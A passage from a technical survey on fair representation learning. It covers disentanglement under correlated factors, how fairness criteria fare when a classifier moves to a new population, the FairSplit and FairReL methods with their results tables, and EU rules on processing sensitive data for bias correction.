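On five of the seven datasets, the shift still reached 15 to 25 percentage points for some representations. This can happen because an image mixes the factors that produce it. Suppose that half of all objects are large, half are close to the camera, the two are unrelated, and an object looks large if it is either. The most accurate classifier labels an object large whenever it looks large, and is right 75% of the time. But it labels every close object large and only half of the distant ones. No recoding of these images can give predictions that are both fair and better than guessing.

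Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled representations were generally fairer, according to five of the six disentanglement scores they used. These representations also gave more accurate predictions, so the team accounted for accuracy by comparing each model with the five closest to it in accuracy. The association weakened but remained on most datasets. They point out that this is a correlation across one set of models, and a different set might not show it.

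Computing these scores requires labels for the hidden factors, which a designer without sensitive labels does not have. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried choosing the representation whose classifier was most accurate. It was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This method depends on the target and the attribute being unrelated. In the loan example, where they are related, the most accurate classifier possible has a parity gap of 40 points.

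*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves a seemingly opposite result, that ordinary training on unbiased data encodes nothing about the attribute, so fair methods have nothing to improve. The proof assumes that the input divides into a part that carries the attribute and a part that does not, and that only the second part helps predict the target. The picture of the object that looks large does not divide this way. The proof also concerns networks trained to predict the target, whereas the autoencoders had to encode everything in the image.

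### When the factors are correlated

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, dropped the assumption that factors are independent. They trained 2,880 networks without labels, most of them on images in which two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, were correlated. Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors in the code. For size and angle, the score rose from 0.08 without the correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, when a typical uncorrelated pair scored 0.09. The rise was much smaller on two other datasets, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Unfairness also increased with the correlation.

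The networks had typically learned two perpendicular directions, but each mixed size and angle. One followed the line along which size and angle increased together, and the other recorded departures from that line. Träuble and colleagues prove that the training objective favors this mixing. A variational autoencoder usually treats its coordinates as independent. If size and angle each had their own coordinate, the model would assign too much probability to combinations that almost never occur in the data, and would fit the data worse.

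Träuble and colleagues used a linear regression to predict size and angle from the two mixed coordinates, then replaced the coordinates with the predictions. This lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labeled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. The linear method can fail when a factor is a category with no natural order, such as race.

Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better still and often separated the factors perfectly, even without labels saying which factor differed. Such pairs are easy to collect for a moving robot arm but hard to collect for people, because an applicant's race can't be changed between photographs.

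Complete labels do not solve the problem for a method that requires independent subspaces. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two normally distributed attributes that have a correlation of 0.8. Each has a noisy measurement, with a noise variance of 0.1. (The published text gives 0.01, but only 0.1 reproduces the results.) Each of two codes is a weighted sum of both measurements and has to predict a different attribute. The last two columns give the percentage of variance that the predictions explain.

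| Requirement | Weight on own / other measurement | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction only | 0.81 / 0.14 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Independent codes | 1.07 / −0.46 | 69.8 | 65.0 |
| Codes independent given either attribute | own only | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The first predictor uses the other measurement to compensate for noise, which helps only while the correlation lasts. The second must subtract almost half of the other measurement to satisfy independence, so it performs worse in both populations. The third requirement allows a code to contain no more information about the other attribute than its own attribute implies. Its predictor loses one point in training and none when the correlation disappears.

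Other researchers have also relaxed the independence requirement. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that the code allow every combination of values, however rare. Adding this requirement to existing methods improved their disentanglement scores by more than 60% on common benchmarks with changing correlations. Much like FD-VAE, *CAD-VAE* (2025) adds a code for the information that the target and sensitive attribute share. It also reduces the dependence that remains between the target and sensitive predictions once the shared code is known.

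### What a change of population does to each criterion

The third requirement resembles the removal within labels described in the previous section, and the loan example shows why that kind of removal carries over better to a new population. Suppose a lender uses a classifier in a second city, where 60% of each group would repay. Suppose also that repayers and defaulters in each group have the same mix of applications as before, so the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

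| Classifier | Loans to A / B, first city | Loans to A / B, second city |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (TPR 67% / 100%, FPR 0% / 25%) | 40 / 40 | 40 / 70 |
| Equal error rates (TPR 80%, FPR 10%) | 52 / 24 | 52 / 52 |

The first classifier satisfied parity exactly, but now has a parity gap of 30 points in a city where the groups repay equally often, because it still offsets a difference in base rates that no longer exists. The second still satisfies equalized odds and no longer has a parity gap. A designer who expects base rates to change therefore has a practical reason to prefer equalized odds, apart from the moral arguments. This advantage disappears if the applications themselves change, for example because people in the second city default for other reasons.

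Funke and colleagues tested the idea on CelebA photographs, selected so that most men smiled and most women did not. Their conditional method shuffles the parts of the code and trains against an adversary, as FFVAE does, but it shuffles only among photographs that share a label. An ordinary classifier failed to recognize 49% of the unsmiling men, and the conditional method failed on 25%. A version with unconditionally independent subspaces seemed to do well on photographs with the reverse pattern but did poorly on those with the original pattern.

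### Reusing a Fair Space for another task

FairSplit uses a mask to divide a representation's coordinates into a Fair Space and a Sensitive Space. Shkabrii and colleagues directly tested whether the Fair Space can be reused for a new task. They trained a small network on features from three frozen image models, with high cheekbones as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. They then fixed the network and the mask, and trained a new linear classifier on the Fair Space to predict whether a person was young, without using gender labels. Each table cell lists ordinary training first and FairSplit second, and the equalized-odds gap is the sum of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

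| Frozen model | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 / 9.1 | 23.6 / 4.8 | 96.5 / 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 / 12.2 | 29.4 / 8.5 | 96.6 / 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 / 9.1 | 35.3 / 7.1 | 95.2 / 90.9 |

The fairness gain persisted when the task changed. On the ResNet-50 features, FairSplit reduced the parity gap by 43% for cheekbones and 48% for youth. On the DINOv2 features, the reductions were 47% and 61%. Shkabrii and colleagues had tuned the settings only on CLIP ViT-L/14, so these reductions did not require retuning for each model.

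A Fair Space trained for youth from the start, on the same CLIP ViT-L/14 features, had an average precision of 95.5, 2.4 points higher than the one reused from another target. With ordinary training, the difference was 1.1 points. Compressing the Fair Space around the classes of one target probably discards some of the information another target needs.

This is encouraging evidence for an honest user with a linear classifier, but it covers only one pair of tasks, both using the same photographs and sensitive attribute. A target more closely tied to gender, such as heavy makeup, would be a harder test. The guarantee is weak for a linear classifier that needs large weights to magnify faint gender cues, and nonlinear probes can still recover gender from the Fair Space.

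### Rare groups

Shkabrii and colleagues also resampled the CelebA training data so that one gender made up 5% of it, with attractiveness as the target. FairSplit's parity gap was 18.2 points, almost unchanged from 18.3 with the original mix. The gap was 54.0 points with ordinary training and 52.3 with an adversarial method. A method that penalizes dependence between the predictions and gender came close to FairSplit, at 19.4. FairSplit's gap at the worst cut-off rose slightly, from 19.6 to 22.8 points.

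The result is better than the mathematics would lead one to expect. For two groups with shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, HSIC is

$$HSIC = 2\,p_A^2\,p_B^2 \times MMD^2$$

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' codes. Moving from the original shares of 58% and 42% to 95% and 5% makes the penalty for the same difference about 26 times smaller. The bound on the gap in average scores also becomes about five times looser. Yet the same penalty weight kept the decisions about as fair as before.

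The experiment shows that FairSplit can tolerate an uneven mix, but not how well it works for a group with few examples in total. Five percent of a dataset as large as CelebA can still be thousands of photographs, whereas COMPAS includes about 260 young women.

### Missing and wrong labels

In another test on CelebA, Shkabrii and colleagues randomly removed or reversed some gender labels and kept every setting the same. Images without a gender label still contributed to the ordinary classification loss.

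| Gender labels | Parity gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50% missing | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 | 82.8 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 84.5 |

Wrong labels did far more damage than missing ones. Having 10% of labels wrong was about as bad as having 30% missing, and having 30% wrong eliminated the entire gain. A designer who doubts some of the labels may therefore do better to delete them.

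The reason is that wrong labels make the groups look more alike than they are. If the groups are equally large and a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the difference between the codes of the two recorded groups is $1 - 2p$ times the true difference. HSIC depends on the square of this difference, so its penalty falls to 64% of its strength under correct labels when 10% of labels are wrong, and to 16% when 30% are wrong. If the errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, a code that is independent of the recorded attribute is also independent of the true one. Raising the penalty weight might therefore recover some of the loss, although the experiment did not try this.

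Real labels are rarely missing or wrong at random. People who distrust a lender may be less willing to state their race, and an employee who guesses race from a photograph will make more mistakes about some people than others. Neither the experiment nor the argument about random errors covers these cases.

### Deepfake detectors on unseen data

*FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how fairness carries over to new data in detectors of deepfakes, which are faces generated or altered by AI. The target is whether a face is fake. The main harm is a false positive, in which the detector labels a real person's face as fake. An ordinary detector did this to Black women more than three times as often as to white men.

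FairReL uses orthogonality for a different purpose than the methods so far. It separates what a pretrained network already knew from what it learns about deepfakes. A singular value decomposition writes each selected weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. FairReL freezes the 1,023 strongest parts and trains only the last. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are all the output and input directions, frozen and trainable together, the orthogonality loss is

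$$L_{orth} = \|U^\top U - I\|^2 + \|V^\top V - I\|^2$$

It is zero when the directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Lu and colleagues state that this "is not a fairness loss".

Two other losses are meant to improve fairness. The first aligns the average codes of the demographic groups, separately for real and fake faces. It applies only to codes produced with the network's frozen parts switched off, where fine-tuning on uneven data tends to introduce group differences. The second splits the network's spatial features into coarse and fine patterns and reduces group differences in the strength of each. It concentrates on the patterns that differ most between groups, which tend to be coarse ones such as skin tone, while traces of forgery are mostly fine patterns.

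Lu and colleagues varied the weight of the orthogonality loss while keeping both fairness losses. The table gives results on Celeb-DF, a dataset that was not used to train the detector. The false-positive disparity is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

| Orthogonality weight | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 77.9 | 79.5 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
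| False-positive disparity | 12.6 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 12.0 |

If the orthogonality loss has too little weight, the trainable part drifts into the frozen directions, and the fairness loss can no longer isolate what fine-tuning added. The harm from too much weight follows from the formula. These matrices have 1,024 directions on each side, so freezing 1,023 leaves only one at right angles to the rest. Strict orthogonality would therefore fix the trainable part's directions and let training change only its strength. Still, the orthogonality loss matters less than the fairness losses. The detector Effort, which has the same split but no fairness losses, had a disparity of 19.6. FairReL reduced this to 12.6 even with an orthogonality weight of zero.

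Lu and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on three other datasets with the same cut-off. They report disparity as a sum over groups. Because two of the datasets have four groups and the others have six, the next table shows that sum divided by the number of groups. The last column gives the largest difference between any two groups in either true-positive or false-positive rate. Each cell lists Effort first and FairReL second.

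| Test data | AUC | Average false-positive deviation | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (training source) | 94.8 / 96.1 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 10.4 / 7.4 |
| Celeb-DF | 78.5 / 80.6 | 4.9 / 2.5 | 13.4 / 7.0 |
| DFD | 84.2 / 86.1 | 4.8 / 3.4 | 15.1 / 9.0 |
| DFDC | 65.1 / 66.3 | 8.7 / 6.4 | 40.3 / 30.0 |

FairReL reduced the largest gap by a similar proportion on the source data, FaceForensics++ (29%), and on DFDC (26%), but the remaining gap was about seven points on FaceForensics++ and 30 on DFDC. An audit on the source data alone would therefore have underestimated the gap on DFDC. The detector also performed poorly on DFDC in general, and its published accuracy there implies that it classified about 37% of real faces as fake. On Celeb-DF, one group has only 30 images, so the small gap there is uncertain.

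### Where the sensitive labels come from

Most of the methods in the preceding sections need the sensitive attribute for training or fitting, and some need it again for each new person. FairReL and FairSplit need it only in training. An auditor also needs it, because measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. Organizations often lack labels for the sensitive attribute because they chose not to ask or privacy rules discouraged asking.

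In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, ethnic origin, religion and health. Gender and age are not on that list, although ordinary data protection rules still apply to them. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. These providers may process the restricted data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be adequate. They must also limit access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that deploy them, so the wording may have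 changed.

The ban on sharing the data makes a reusable representation attractive, because one organization could hold the labels, train the Fair Space and share only the result. But the network retains what it learned from the labels even after the organization deletes them, so the organization should at least remove the Sensitive Space before sharing anything.
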